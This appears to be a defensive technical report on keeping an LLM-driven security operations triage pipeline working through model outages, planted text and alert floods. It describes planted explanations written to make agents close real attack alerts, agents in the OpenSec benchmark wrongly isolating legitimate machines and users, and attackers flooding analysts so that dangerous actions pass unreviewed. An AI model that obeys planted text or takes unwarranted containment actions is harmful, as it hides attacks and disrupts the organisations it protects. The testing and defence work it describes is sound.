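| Enrichment, such as looking up an address's reputation | Continue, and record what is missing | One missing fact seldom decides a case, and waiting for it occupies a worker |
| Triage verdict | Record "undecided" and keep the alert open | Closing the alert could hide an attack |
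| Reversible containment, such as isolating one laptop | Act only if a rule approved in advance applies; otherwise ask a person | Delay helps an intruder, but the SOC can undo a mistake |
| Irreversible or far-reaching action, such as wiping a server or revoking every employee's access | Do nothing until a person approves | A mistake could do more damage than the attack |

The enrichment default needs one exception. The pipeline should not accept a "benign" verdict that depends on a missing fact, such as whether a file matches known malware.

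Whether containment is reversible depends on the machine as well as the action. An employee can work on another laptop for an hour, but a shop whose payment server is offline for an hour may never recover the lost orders. Kang and colleagues would require a rehearsed way to undo every reversible action. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until the team has retested it. In their example SOC, the agent can propose containment but not carry it out if its information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date. That rule would have prevented the migration mistake, but nobody has yet measured how well the whole scheme works in a real SOC.

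Security staff disagree about how much to automate. In the interview study *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one participant considered automated actions too risky, while another thought delay was riskier because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The second argument is reasonable for one employee's account, but much less so for 500 accounts or the administrator's own.

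Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated this trade-off on an artificial company network with 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. When software acted on a language model's confident verdicts, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell to six a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. The software also closed alerts that the model labelled benign, including some about real attacks. It took 16 containment actions a day, two of them against harmless activity.

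These results support automatic action in a few clear cases, and a SOC can enforce that limit by restricting the agent to a fixed list of permitted actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that does this. The paper cites US government guidance for industrial control systems, which limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted.

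There is also good reason to keep people involved in irreversible repairs. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models data from ten compromised cloud machines. On every machine, each model missed at least one problem or failed to plan a repair for it. An agent that wipes a server after an incomplete investigation could destroy evidence of the problems it missed.

### Recording "undecided"

The pipeline should record the outcome as "undecided", separate from "benign", and include the reason, such as an expired deadline, a refusal or an outage. If an agent looks for similar past cases, as one of Elastic's does, a stalled investigation recorded as "benign" becomes evidence that the next similar alert is harmless. Any rule that automatically closes inactive cases should leave undecided ones open.

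An agent can also finish with an uncertain verdict. Canale's models could label an alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", and the pipeline closed any alert labelled "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. With a small Gemini model, the pipeline left no open alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Canale then raised the threshold to 0.9 and stopped the model from closing the highest-risk alerts. These changes recovered six of the 17 attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

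A confidence threshold is useful only if the stated confidence varies with the evidence. Canale's specially trained small models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the threshold had no effect on them.

A fixed rule that runs before the model is more dependable. In Canale's full pipeline, certain severe signals and high-risk alerts went to analysts regardless of the model's output. Over three simulations, these routes covered 102 of the 127 detected attacks. With such a rule, those alerts would still reach analysts if the model locked up.

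### Outages without an attacker

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time for about half an hour. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Claude's errors ended at 16:16 and that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. A routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from 14:43 to 15:17.

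If every model call had failed during Claude's outage, the ten-worker pipeline would have accumulated about 1,150 unfinished alerts. With spare capacity for 200 alerts an hour, it would have needed nearly six hours to catch up. The real effect would have been smaller, because the providers reported elevated error rates rather than a complete failure.

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but simultaneous failures of all three services are unusual. The companies have not identified a common cause. A second provider would probably have helped some SOCs that day, because the reported OpenAI problems affected ChatGPT and Codex, and neither account mentions OpenAI's API. The API did fail on 25 July, in OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*.

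Switching to a smaller model from the same provider may not help. On 23 November, errors affected Anthropic's models from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Mythos 5.2 in an incident that lasted 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

### Fallbacks and what they share with the failed agent

A fallback can only help if it doesn't depend on whatever failed. These are the main options, from the most capable to the least:

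| Fallback | What it shares with the failed agent | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable model from another provider | The evidence, the tools and perhaps the cloud network | One provider's outage or exhausted quota |
| A smaller model on the SOC's own computers, with a narrower task | The evidence and the tools | Outages at every outside provider |
| A fixed playbook | The tools, the log server and the pipeline's login credentials | All model failures, and most planted text |
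| A plain queue for people | The alert store and the company's sign-in service | Failure of the agents and playbooks |

A second model from another provider can usually take over the whole investigation, if the SOC has arranged a large enough quota and checked in advance that the model writes its verdict in the form the pipeline expects. At the token use assumed earlier, ordinary alerts need 16 million tokens an hour, so a backup account with a quota of 4 million an hour would cover only a quarter of them.

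The same planted text may stop both models. The texts in earlier sections that prolonged an agent's run worked on models from several companies. Canale found that text written to get an alert closed can also work on more than one model. A program had written 227 innocent-sounding explanations for attacks, adjusting them against two Gemini models. Canale then tried them on a small local model that had not been used to develop them. It wrongly closed 28 per cent of attack cases without the added text and 36 to 40 per cent with it. The effect was modest, and these texts caused wrong verdicts instead of stalls, but switching models is not a reliable defence against planted text.

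A model on the SOC's own computers keeps working when outside providers fail. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that teams ask whether they could switch to capacity they control without going through a purchasing process if their provider refused to process their files during an incident. Hugging Face made such a switch in July 2026, when guardrails on commercial models blocked its investigation.

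How much a small model can safely do depends heavily on its training. The 4-billion-parameter model that Canale used closed 84 per cent of attack alerts before special training. After two rounds of training on labelled alerts, it closed 2 per cent of alerts about familiar types of attack and 13 per cent about unfamiliar types. In the full pipeline, the trained model let through as few attacks as Gemini 4 but raised 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. The training and test alerts came from the same simulator, so a real SOC should expect worse results. A small model without such training can still extract addresses from a report or suggest which alerts look urgent, but it should not close any alerts.

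Keeping a local model ready can be expensive. Canale estimates that a reserved graphics processor costs about $190 for two days, compared with $2 for the Gemini 4 calls it would replace. A SOC that already owns suitable hardware would find a local model easier to justify.

Playbooks can still collect the standard evidence and carry out approved containment, although they don't reason about the alert. Like the agent, they stop working if the log server fails, so the plain queue should hold enough information for an analyst to start without the pipeline. Analysts should also be able to open the queue if the usual sign-in service is down. The queue preserves the alerts, but analysts can process far fewer than the agents can.

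When a provider fails, the pipeline should use a circuit breaker to choose one fallback for all alerts, so that workers don't lose time waiting for that provider on every alert.

### Resuming an interrupted investigation

When the agent is available again, it should continue from saved progress where it can. The SOC needs to store that progress on its own systems. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that Codex users had trouble resuming existing conversations during an OpenAI outage on 1 December 2026. A SOC whose case notes existed only in such conversations could not have passed them to another model.

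After each step, the pipeline can save the facts found so far, the location of the evidence, and any requested actions. It should also record which file or log the agent is about to read, because that is the most likely cause if the run then fails. Saving facts in a fixed format is safer than saving the whole conversation, which could carry planted text into a new run.

Suppose an agent is investigating a laptop. It asks for the laptop to be isolated, opens a suspicious file and stops responding. A safe restart could go as follows:

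1. The store assigns the case to one new worker and gives that worker a higher number than the previous one. The response tools reject requests that carry the old number, in case the first worker starts running again.
2. The pipeline starts a new conversation with the saved facts but without the suspicious file. It sends the file to conventional analysis and marks it as not yet examined.
3. Ordinary software checks whether the laptop is already isolated.
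4. The agent checks for events since the interruption, because three-hour-old evidence may no longer describe the laptop's condition.
5. The agent continues with what remains of its budget. If it fails again, the alert stays "undecided" and goes to a person.

Actions are easier to repeat safely when they specify a final state. "Make sure this laptop is isolated" has the same result whether the software runs it once or three times, but "Reset this password" does not, so it needs the protection against duplicates described earlier. Approvals also need an expiry time. If an analyst approves a server shutdown at 13:00, they may not want the pipeline to carry it out at 16:30, when the server could be handling the evening's orders.

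An interruption caused by an outage is simpler to handle because the agent can safely reread the same evidence. But the cause isn't always clear, especially if planted text stops an agent during an outage. If agents are finishing other alerts again but one keeps failing, the evidence in that alert is the more likely cause.

### Testing the policy "contain when in doubt"

Isolating a machine whenever an investigation fails can disrupt legitimate systems, but some SOCs may accept that risk because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack. The best available test of this idea comes from research on agents that isolate systems too readily. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, warns that misleading evidence can cause agents to shut down legitimate systems. It is based on a paper by Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*.

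Barnes built a simulator in which an agent investigates an attack while it is happening. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to copy it out. The agent has 15 steps. It can read logs, alerts and emails; isolate a machine; block a domain; reset a user's account; or submit a report. Every scenario also contains planted text meant to mislead the agent. The simulator scores only the actions the agent takes, not those it recommends.

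The paper tested four models, with 40 runs each, and Barnes later published results for eight in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026):

| Model | Runs with any containment | Runs with a wrong containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
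| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

All eight models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also contained uninvolved machines, domains or users. GPT-5.2's 82.5 per cent in the third column is the share of runs with at least one such mistake, not the share of its actions that were wrong. In the four-model comparison, the models made about four wrong containments for every ten correct ones.

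Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it investigated for longer before acting. The figures only partly support this. Sonnet 4.5 took a containment action in 25 runs and made a mistake in 18 of them, or 72 per cent. GPT-5.2 Codex acted much earlier but made a mistake in 24 of the 39 runs where it acted, or 62 per cent. Sonnet 4.5's mistake rate across all runs is lower largely because of the runs in which it did nothing.

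In all 15 runs in which Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action, the attacker got as far as copying out data. This is the best evidence for "contain when in doubt", but the test favoured that policy because every run contained a real attack, so some containment was always justified. Most alerts in a real SOC are harmless, so the same policy would lead an agent to contain innocent targets more often.

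The planted text explains only some of the mistakes. Agents acted on details from planted text that resembled normal security records in 15 to 25 per cent of runs in the four-model test, and in up to 45 per cent with the newer Claude models. Crude planted instructions seldom worked. GPT-5.2 also tended to make mistakes unrelated to the planted text, such as blocking harmless billing and human-resources domains. The study had no runs without planted text, so it can't show how much the misleading evidence added to the mistakes.

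The test conditions may have made the agents look worse. OpenSec (2026), the project's results page, states that the researchers limited each reply to 600 tokens and set no explicit reasoning options. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no separate reasoning. The scoring did not penalise missed containment, and all of these models are now old. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a current SOC agent. However, newer models are not necessarily more careful, since the two newest Claude models in the table made more mistakes than Sonnet 4.5.

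Promptfoo recommends requiring an agent to check trusted evidence about a target before containing it. This is sensible but not sufficient. Sonnet 4.6 checked such evidence before 72 per cent of its containments, more than any other model, and still made a mistake in 92.5 per cent of its runs. A check counts towards the 72 per cent even if the evidence showed nothing wrong. A useful rule would have ordinary software confirm that the evidence indicates a compromise, for example that a sensor on the machine has detected known malware.

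"Contain when in doubt" performs even worse when the doubt comes from a pipeline failure. An outage as long as Anthropic's on 23 November could leave the example pipeline with up to 520 unfinished alerts. Isolating every machine or account named in them could shut down much of the company, even with no attacker involved. An attacker who knew the policy could also plant text that stalls investigations of an important server, and the SOC would then take the server offline itself.

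A safer policy is to isolate a machine in an unfinished case only when independent evidence points to that machine and the SOC can quickly reverse the isolation. The pipeline also needs a limit on automatic isolations, such as five machines an hour, after which a person has to approve each one. Isolating a critical server would always need approval.

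## When should a case go to a person, and how can analysts avoid being overwhelmed?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a human analyst, who gets the alerts that stay "undecided", approves the isolation of important servers and checks the dead-letter queue. Handing a case from an agent to an analyst is called escalation. Analysts work far more slowly than agents, so an attacker who can't stop the agents may still be able to stall the SOC by making the agents escalate too many cases.

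### Reasons to escalate

| Trigger | Example | What the analyst has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit reached | The agent was still finding new evidence after 3 minutes | Whether the case deserves a longer investigation |
| Low confidence | A login looks normal, but its origin is unknown | Which missing fact would settle the case |
| Conflicting evidence | The agent calls a file harmless, but a sensor saw it steal passwords | Which source to believe |
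| High-impact action | The agent wants to isolate a payment server | Whether to approve the action |
| Signs of tampering | A file contains instructions to a language model | Whether the text influenced the agent's findings |

Ordinary software should check for these triggers, because planted text can mislead an agent into not escalating a case. The software can time the run, compare the verdict with results from other sensors and check whether the proposed action is on a list of high-impact ones. Low confidence is harder to check because the model usually generates the confidence score.

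Some of these cases can wait. If the analysis of a crude phishing email reaches the time limit, the pipeline can try conventional analysis before involving an analyst. But a request to isolate a payment server during a suspected break-in needs an answer within minutes.

### A system that escalated half its alerts

*WARDEN*, Zane's 2026 master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an agent that can give "needs human review" as a verdict. The agent starts each investigation with a score of about 50 out of 100. It raises the score for evidence of an attack, such as an address on a list of known threats, and lowers it for signs of harmless activity. It treats a score above 70 as a real threat and a score below 30 as a false positive, and sends anything in between to a person.

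Analysts at a working SOC tried WARDEN on 60 real alerts in May and June 2026. It sent 32 of them (53 per cent) to human review and labelled 20 as false positives and eight as real threats. Fixed rules had closed nine of the false positives before they reached the agent, so the agent escalated 63 per cent of the alerts it investigated. For alerts from Microsoft's antivirus software, the share was 75 per cent. Zane considers this reasonable because such an alert doesn't always show whether the malware ran before the software removed it.

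WARDEN also has a "challenger", a second model that reviews severe or uncertain cases. It reviewed 35 of the 60 alerts, and those investigations took about two minutes longer on average than the others. It changed the confidence score in four cases but never the verdict. It corrected details and pointed out missing evidence, but it didn't reduce the number of cases analysts had to review.

The analysts rated 54 of the 60 investigations as good. This is encouraging, but they were judging reports without an independent record of which alerts were real attacks. They also chose which alerts to submit, and Zane describes these alerts as ambiguous in one sentence and simple in the next. The 53 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many ordinary alerts such a system would escalate.

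### What a useful handover contains

One of WARDEN's cases shows how a good handover can save time. An administrator had taken about two seconds to remove 13 accounts from Enterprise Admins, the most powerful group in a company's Windows network. The agent investigated for nearly five minutes and found that 12 of the accounts were filed under deactivated users and the other belonged to a security scanner, so the change looked like a legitimate clean-up.

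However, the agent couldn't find out which computer the administrator had used, so it couldn't rule out a stolen password. It escalated the case with a score of 45 and recommended identifying that computer first, which let the analyst start with one specific question instead of a large volume of logs.

The report also discussed the company's procedures for departing employees at length. Zane sees this as a weakness, because such remarks belong in a security audit and slow down the investigation. A shorter handover could contain:

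- the question the analyst has to answer, and how soon
- the evidence, with links to the original records
- the steps the agent completed, and those that failed
- the reason the agent stopped
- any actions it has taken or wants to take

The reason the agent stopped affects what the analyst does next. If the log server failed, the analyst may only need to repeat a search. If the agent ran out of time while still finding evidence, the case may need a much longer investigation. If the agent found planted text, the handover should show it as quoted evidence and warn the analyst not to paste it into another model.

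### How many cases four analysts can handle

Suppose the SOC with the ten-worker pipeline has four analysts on duty, and each case takes one analyst 30 minutes. Together they can handle eight cases an hour, or 2 per cent of the 400 alerts that arrive in that time. The 3-minute limit in the earlier example cut off 2 per cent of normal investigations, so sending those to analysts would take up all their time even without an attack.

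An attacker could make this far worse by causing 67 stalled cases an hour, which the ten workers can just about absorb on top of the ordinary alerts because of the 3-minute limit. If every stalled case then goes to a person, the bottleneck moves from the workers to the analysts. The SOC would need about 34 analysts (67 × 0.5 hours) to keep up. With only four, the backlog grows by 59 cases an hour, and after the first hour a new case waits more than seven hours.

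WARDEN escalated 53 per cent of the selected alerts its analysts submitted, which was manageable because they submitted only 60 in about six weeks. Escalating the same share of all alerts would send 213 cases an hour to people and require about 107 analysts.

Better handovers help, but they are not enough on their own. If they cut the time per case from 30 minutes to 10, four analysts could handle 24 cases an hour, but 67 cases an hour would still need 12 analysts. The SOC therefore has to limit how many cases reach people and rank cases by the harm a mistake could do. The rest stay open as "undecided" while the pipeline tries other tools or waits for spare capacity.

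### Protecting analysts' attention

Analysts finish fewer cases if new alerts keep interrupting them. Huang and Zhu modelled this in RADAMS, part of their work on informational denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust the people monitoring a system by flooding them with alerts. The model uses the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological finding that people work best under moderate stress, so in the model an operator's efficiency falls once too many alerts have arrived during an inspection.

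The simplest version of the model leaves out stress and describes an operator who drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, an inspection needs a time d, and the software hides the next m alerts. The chance that the operator has enough time to finish is:

P = e^(−βd) × (1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!)

The product βd is the average number of alerts that arrive during one inspection, so doubling the alert rate does the same harm as doubling the length of each inspection.

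If a case needs 30 minutes and a new request arrives every 10 minutes on average, βd is 3. An analyst who switches to every new request has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the case. Hiding the next five requests raises that chance to 92 per cent.

Hiding alerts is also risky, because some of them may be real attacks. In a numerical example from their first paper, Huang and Zhu found that hiding a few alerts reduced the overall risk, but hiding more raised it again. When leaving an alert uninspected did far more harm than a correct verdict did good, it was best to hide none and give every alert a quick look. A SOC should therefore keep showing analysts the few types of alert that it must not miss.

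RADAMS also sets a maximum time for each type of alert and reminds the operator to move on when that time runs out. People tend to stay with a case they have already spent a long time on, so a deadline can help them much as it helps an agent.

The RADAMS simulations model an industrial control room where most inspections take between 8 and 20 seconds, so a SOC can't use the results to decide how many requests to hold back during a half-hour investigation. Fewer interruptions would probably still help analysts.

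OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents, includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which attackers exploit the limits of the people who check an agent's decisions. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions, reserving human review for high-risk anomalies, and adjusting the amount of oversight to the risk, the agent's confidence and the context.

Adjusting oversight automatically could create a new weakness. If the pipeline requires fewer approvals when analysts are busy, an attacker can flood them first and then get a dangerous action through without review. The rules for irreversible actions should stay the same however long the queue is.

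### When reviewers trust the agent too much

Even an analyst with enough time may simply agree with the agent. This was the main worry in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, an August 2026 study based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-team members and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they sketched a workflow that used language models, argued against their own design, and rated five risks the researchers chose.

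In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above false statements by models, bias, data leaks and outdated models. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed human causes such as time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and growing familiarity. Some people also feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. A flood of alerts would make the time pressure and fatigue worse when careful review matters most.

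One SOC manager described how people can get into the habit of skipping reviews. The tool works well, so someone skips one review, then another, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody intended to delegate.

The participants suggested many safeguards but used few of the technical ones. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents to draw on, but only one used it. None had trained a model on their own data. Human review was already standard practice, and some organisations required two people to approve a new playbook. Many wanted models to explain their reasoning, although one engineer warned that a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

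The study recorded opinions and did not measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. The participants had all used language models, most worked in Western Europe, and the first interviews took place in January 2025, when models were much weaker. The findings about the human causes of over-reliance are less likely to be out of date. More accurate models could make over-reliance worse, because reviewers would have fewer reasons to doubt them.

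### Approval and supervision

The SOC can require a person to approve each action, or let the agent act while a person supervises and can intervene. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos, in an interview with PCQuest, called these "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". They have opposite effects when nobody is watching:

| | Approval before action | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Waits for an answer | Acts, and an analyst can stop or reverse the action |
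| What takes the analyst's time | Every proposed action | Actions that look wrong |
| If nobody responds | The attack may continue | A mistake may continue |
| Best suited to | Irreversible or far-reaching actions | Narrow actions that are easy to reverse |

In the email bombing case that Darktrace described, the attacker's scan continued while the software waited for approval. If the software had been allowed to act without approval, under a person's supervision, it could have stopped the scan sooner. But if an agent wrongly isolates a payment server at 3 a.m. while the supervisor is asleep, the company may lose orders until morning.

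Every approval request needs a plan for what happens if the analyst doesn't answer. The pipeline might phone the analyst on duty, try a second analyst after 5 minutes and call a manager after 10. It shouldn't rely on email, which an attacker can flood. If none of them answers, the pipeline should record that the request expired, keep the alert open and never treat silence as approval.

The SOC can also authorise smaller precautions in advance. Bugal's examples were restricting a suspicious process so that it can't move between systems, and preventing a user from opening new sessions. These precautions can slow an attacker while a larger action awaits approval. They can also disrupt legitimate work, so they need the same limits as automatic isolation.

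When a case needs a person's approval, the pipeline should save the case, release the worker and resume when the person answers. Otherwise, if ten cases an hour each waited an hour for approval, they would occupy all ten workers, by Little's law.

An approval should cover one action on one named target and expire after a set time. If an analyst approves isolating a laptop and the agent then finds that the laptop runs part of the payroll system, the agent should have to ask again. Expiry also clears stale requests from the analyst's queue, such as 40 requests to block an address that the attacker has stopped using. The alerts that prompted those requests stay open until they have a verdict.

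### How much to automate

The strongest argument for more autonomy is that four analysts can't review 400 alerts an hour. The security chiefs in the interview study considered automation essential for this reason. One had already automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. According to Bugal, autonomous systems at Sophos review, resolve and close more than half of all cases. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the closed cases were real attacks.

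The argument for more review is that a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm, and models often lack local knowledge. One manager said a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information about the schedule. Another participant asked who would be responsible if a model's mistake let ransomware into a customer's network.

Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. But false alarms use up analysts' time. If a more cautious model escalated an extra 5 per cent of the 400 alerts an hour, the 20 added cases would require ten more analysts. At that volume, the SOC has to automate most routine verdicts. Analysts' time is better spent on high-impact actions, serious alerts with conflicting evidence, and a random sample of the cases that the agent closed.

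### Batching and extra staff

If the 67 stalled cases come from one phishing campaign, ordinary software may be able to sort them into five groups. Four analysts working separately can finish five 30-minute reviews within an hour. Given the earlier warnings about grouping, one review should settle only the cases that match on every important detail.

Batching approvals is riskier because an analyst who sees a button to isolate 20 laptops may not notice that one of the machines is a server. The pipeline should list unusual or critical targets separately and require a decision on each. Non-urgent requests can arrive together every half hour, so analysts can finish a case without interruption.

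Extra staff help with moderate surges. If four on-call analysts join the four on duty, the team can handle 16 cases an hour, which is enough for a bad evening with 12 an hour. If 67 cases arrive an hour, the backlog would still grow by 51 an hour. The SOC should call the extra staff when the oldest serious case has waited too long, before a large backlog builds up. It also needs cover outside office hours, since email floods often arrive on a Friday.

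### Keeping analysts in practice

Analysts who rarely investigate without an agent may not be able to take over when it fails. One participant in the interview study compared this to navigation, asking, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" Some participants also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. Inexperienced analysts, who often get the most help from models, may therefore be the least able to check them.

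Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days of a deployment especially important for reviewing an agent's decisions. Reviews should continue after that, because the interviews suggest that people check less as they become used to a tool. A SOC could have analysts review a small random sample of closed cases, recording their own verdict on each before seeing the agent's. This gives analysts practice and makes it harder for them to agree with the agent out of habit.

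One such review an hour would take an eighth of the four analysts' time. If the agent wrongly closed 1 per cent of its cases, the analysts would find a mistake about once every four days from 24 reviews a day. That is enough to notice a widespread problem but not a rare one, so the sample should include more of the alert types where a mistake would be serious.

Analysts also need to practise with the basic tools. One security chief praised a product that writes log searches because it required no technical knowledge. If that product depends on the same model service as the agents, an outage would disable both, and analysts would have to write the searches themselves.

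## How can a team test whether its pipeline would survive an attack?

A SOC can rehearse an attack on its pipeline with harmless substitutes, such as a burst of dummy alerts or a tool that stops responding. But it needs the right measurements first, because a locked-up pipeline can look healthy on an ordinary dashboard.

### Measurements that reveal a lock-up early

Average response time can hide alerts that never get a verdict. Suppose the ten-worker pipeline receives 400 alerts an hour. It reaches a verdict on 380 of them in about a minute each, and the other 20 end in refusals. After a day, 480 alerts have no verdict, but the average is still about a minute because it includes only finished investigations.

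Accuracy has the same weakness. Verdict correctness at Elastic rose from 60 to 92 per cent, but that figure excludes alerts without a verdict. Google Cloud's *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* lists the agent's verdicts, time saved and usage as key metrics. All three could look normal while the agent skipped every alert beyond its limit.

An average also hides a few very long cases. If 1 per cent of alerts take 20 minutes and the rest take one, the average rises only from 60 to 71 seconds. Yet those four cases an hour use nearly 40 per cent of the pipeline's spare worker time. The following measurements would reveal such problems sooner (the alarm levels are illustrative):

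| Measurement | What it can reveal | Possible alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unexamined alert | A stuck case or a growing queue | 5 minutes for urgent alerts |
| Share of alerts with no verdict after an hour | Skipped, refused or lost alerts | 1 per cent, or any urgent alert |
| Slowest 1 per cent of run times | A few very long cases | Twice the usual figure for that type of alert |
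| Tokens and tool calls per case | Loops and reasoning inflation | Twice the usual figure for that type of alert |
| Refusals | Planted text or a change to a guardrail | Three times the usual hourly number |
| Use of each quota | A quota that will run out early | On course to run out before it refills |

The SOC should measure the age of the oldest alert separately for each priority. If it measured only the oldest alert overall, a phishing report that had waited nine hours, as planned, would hide an urgent alert that had waited ten minutes.

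The age of the oldest waiting alert is also slow to reveal a flood. In the earlier example of 2,000 extra reports in an hour, it takes about 13 minutes to reach 10 minutes. The expected wait for a new alert (the backlog divided by the completion rate) passes 10 minutes after just over three minutes. But the expected wait barely changes when a single case gets stuck, so the SOC needs both figures.

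Some systems already record what a team needs to find stuck investigations. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes three states for an investigation: not run, running and completed. An investigation still "running" after the agent's 20-minute maximum has probably stalled. One marked "not run" may be about to start or may never start, so the SOC also has to check when the alert arrived.

A SOC that runs its own model should count the tokens it sends, because the model server may process tokens that its own counter misses. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied vLLM, a program for running language models, while clients cancelled and retried requests. vLLM's counter missed a third to half of the prompt tokens processed, because the counter records a prompt only when the model starts to answer.

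### Test alerts and a watchdog

Measurements of real alerts are hard to interpret when few arrive, such as at night. A SOC can extend the NCSC's log-marker idea by triggering a harmless test alert every few minutes and checking that the pipeline returns the right verdict in time. For example, a dummy account could log in from an address reserved for testing. The test should start with the login itself so that it also covers log collection and the detection rule.

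*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) shows how a test can cover too little. In its test, a SOC tool received 10 artificial events a second and raised an alert after 2.31 seconds on average and 2.48 seconds at most. The alert rule needed 25 events, which take about that long to arrive, so the test measured little besides that wait. The test also stopped at the alert, so it did not cover the agent's investigation.

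A test alert has to reach the agent to be useful. If a fixed rule closes the alert first, the test will keep passing even when every agent is down. The SOC therefore needs several kinds of test alert, including one for each priority and one that the agent should escalate. It should keep test alerts out of the case history that agents search.

Sending one test alert every five minutes adds only 3 per cent to the example pipeline's load. It reveals a complete outage quickly, but a partial failure may take hours to show up. If the pipeline loses 5 per cent of its alerts at random, 12 test alerts an hour have a 46 per cent chance of revealing the loss within an hour and a 91 per cent chance within four. The SOC therefore still has to compare the number of real alerts with the number of verdicts.

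A watchdog is a small program that checks for the expected verdicts and alerts someone when one is missing. It should run on a separate machine, with its own login and no language model. If it used the same model provider as the agents, one outage could stop both. It should send its warnings by phone or pager, not email.

The watchdog can fail too, so it should send a signal every minute to an outside service that phones the SOC if the signals stop. The watchdog can also monitor the log sources. A guide from the Google Cloud Security Community calls a log source that has stopped sending data "a significant security blind spot" and explains how to set alarms for stalled feeds in Google's monitoring service. A SOC whose agent also runs on Google's systems would still need a watchdog elsewhere.

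### Six tests with pass criteria

A team can test its pipeline by deliberately causing failures, which engineers call fault injection. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them in a live system. A SOC should start with a copy of its pipeline that has its own quota, then repeat the tests on the live system while analysts are ready to take over.

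The limits below are for the ten-worker pipeline with the defences described earlier: a 3-minute cap per case, workers and quota reserved for urgent alerts, a circuit breaker and a backup model. The delay runs from an alert's arrival until it has a verdict or an analyst has started on it. In the last test, it runs until someone answers the request.

| Test | What the team simulates | Longest delay for an urgent alert | Time to recover |
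|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of ordinary alerts | 2,000 varied phishing reports in an hour | 5 minutes | Every report has a verdict within 10 hours of the burst's end |
| Tool that never answers | A reputation service that accepts requests but doesn't reply for 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Lookups resume within 5 minutes, and delayed alerts have verdicts within 75 |
| Model that always refuses | 30 minutes of refusals from the main model | 5 minutes | Delayed alerts have verdicts within 75 minutes |
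| Case that uses its whole budget | 30 dummy cases an hour that run until the limit stops them | 5 minutes | Each worker is free within 15 seconds of the limit |
| Exhausted quota | No tokens for ordinary alerts for 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Delayed alerts have verdicts within 75 minutes |
| Absent approver | The analyst on duty doesn't answer | 15 minutes | The case resumes within a minute of an answer |

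The 75-minute limit allows for up to 200 delayed alerts, the number that arrive in half an hour. The pipeline's spare capacity can clear them in an hour, leaving a margin of 15 minutes. The pipeline also fails a test if it loses an alert or closes one as harmless because of the simulated fault.

Each SOC has to choose limits that suit its own tools. By default, Google's triage agent waits five minutes after an alert before starting, so that related events can arrive. A SOC with that setting can't meet a five-minute limit even when alerts are few.

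A team can test its pipeline with a burst of ordinary alerts, but it has to keep measuring after the burst ends because retries can prolong the overload. Zhang and Wang ran a small model at 60 per cent of its capacity, then sent it 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds. Without retries, it recovered eight to nine minutes later. When clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, none of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst got an answer in time. Four attempts per request had raised the load from 60 to 240 per cent of capacity. Cancelling abandoned requests helped but never restored normal service.

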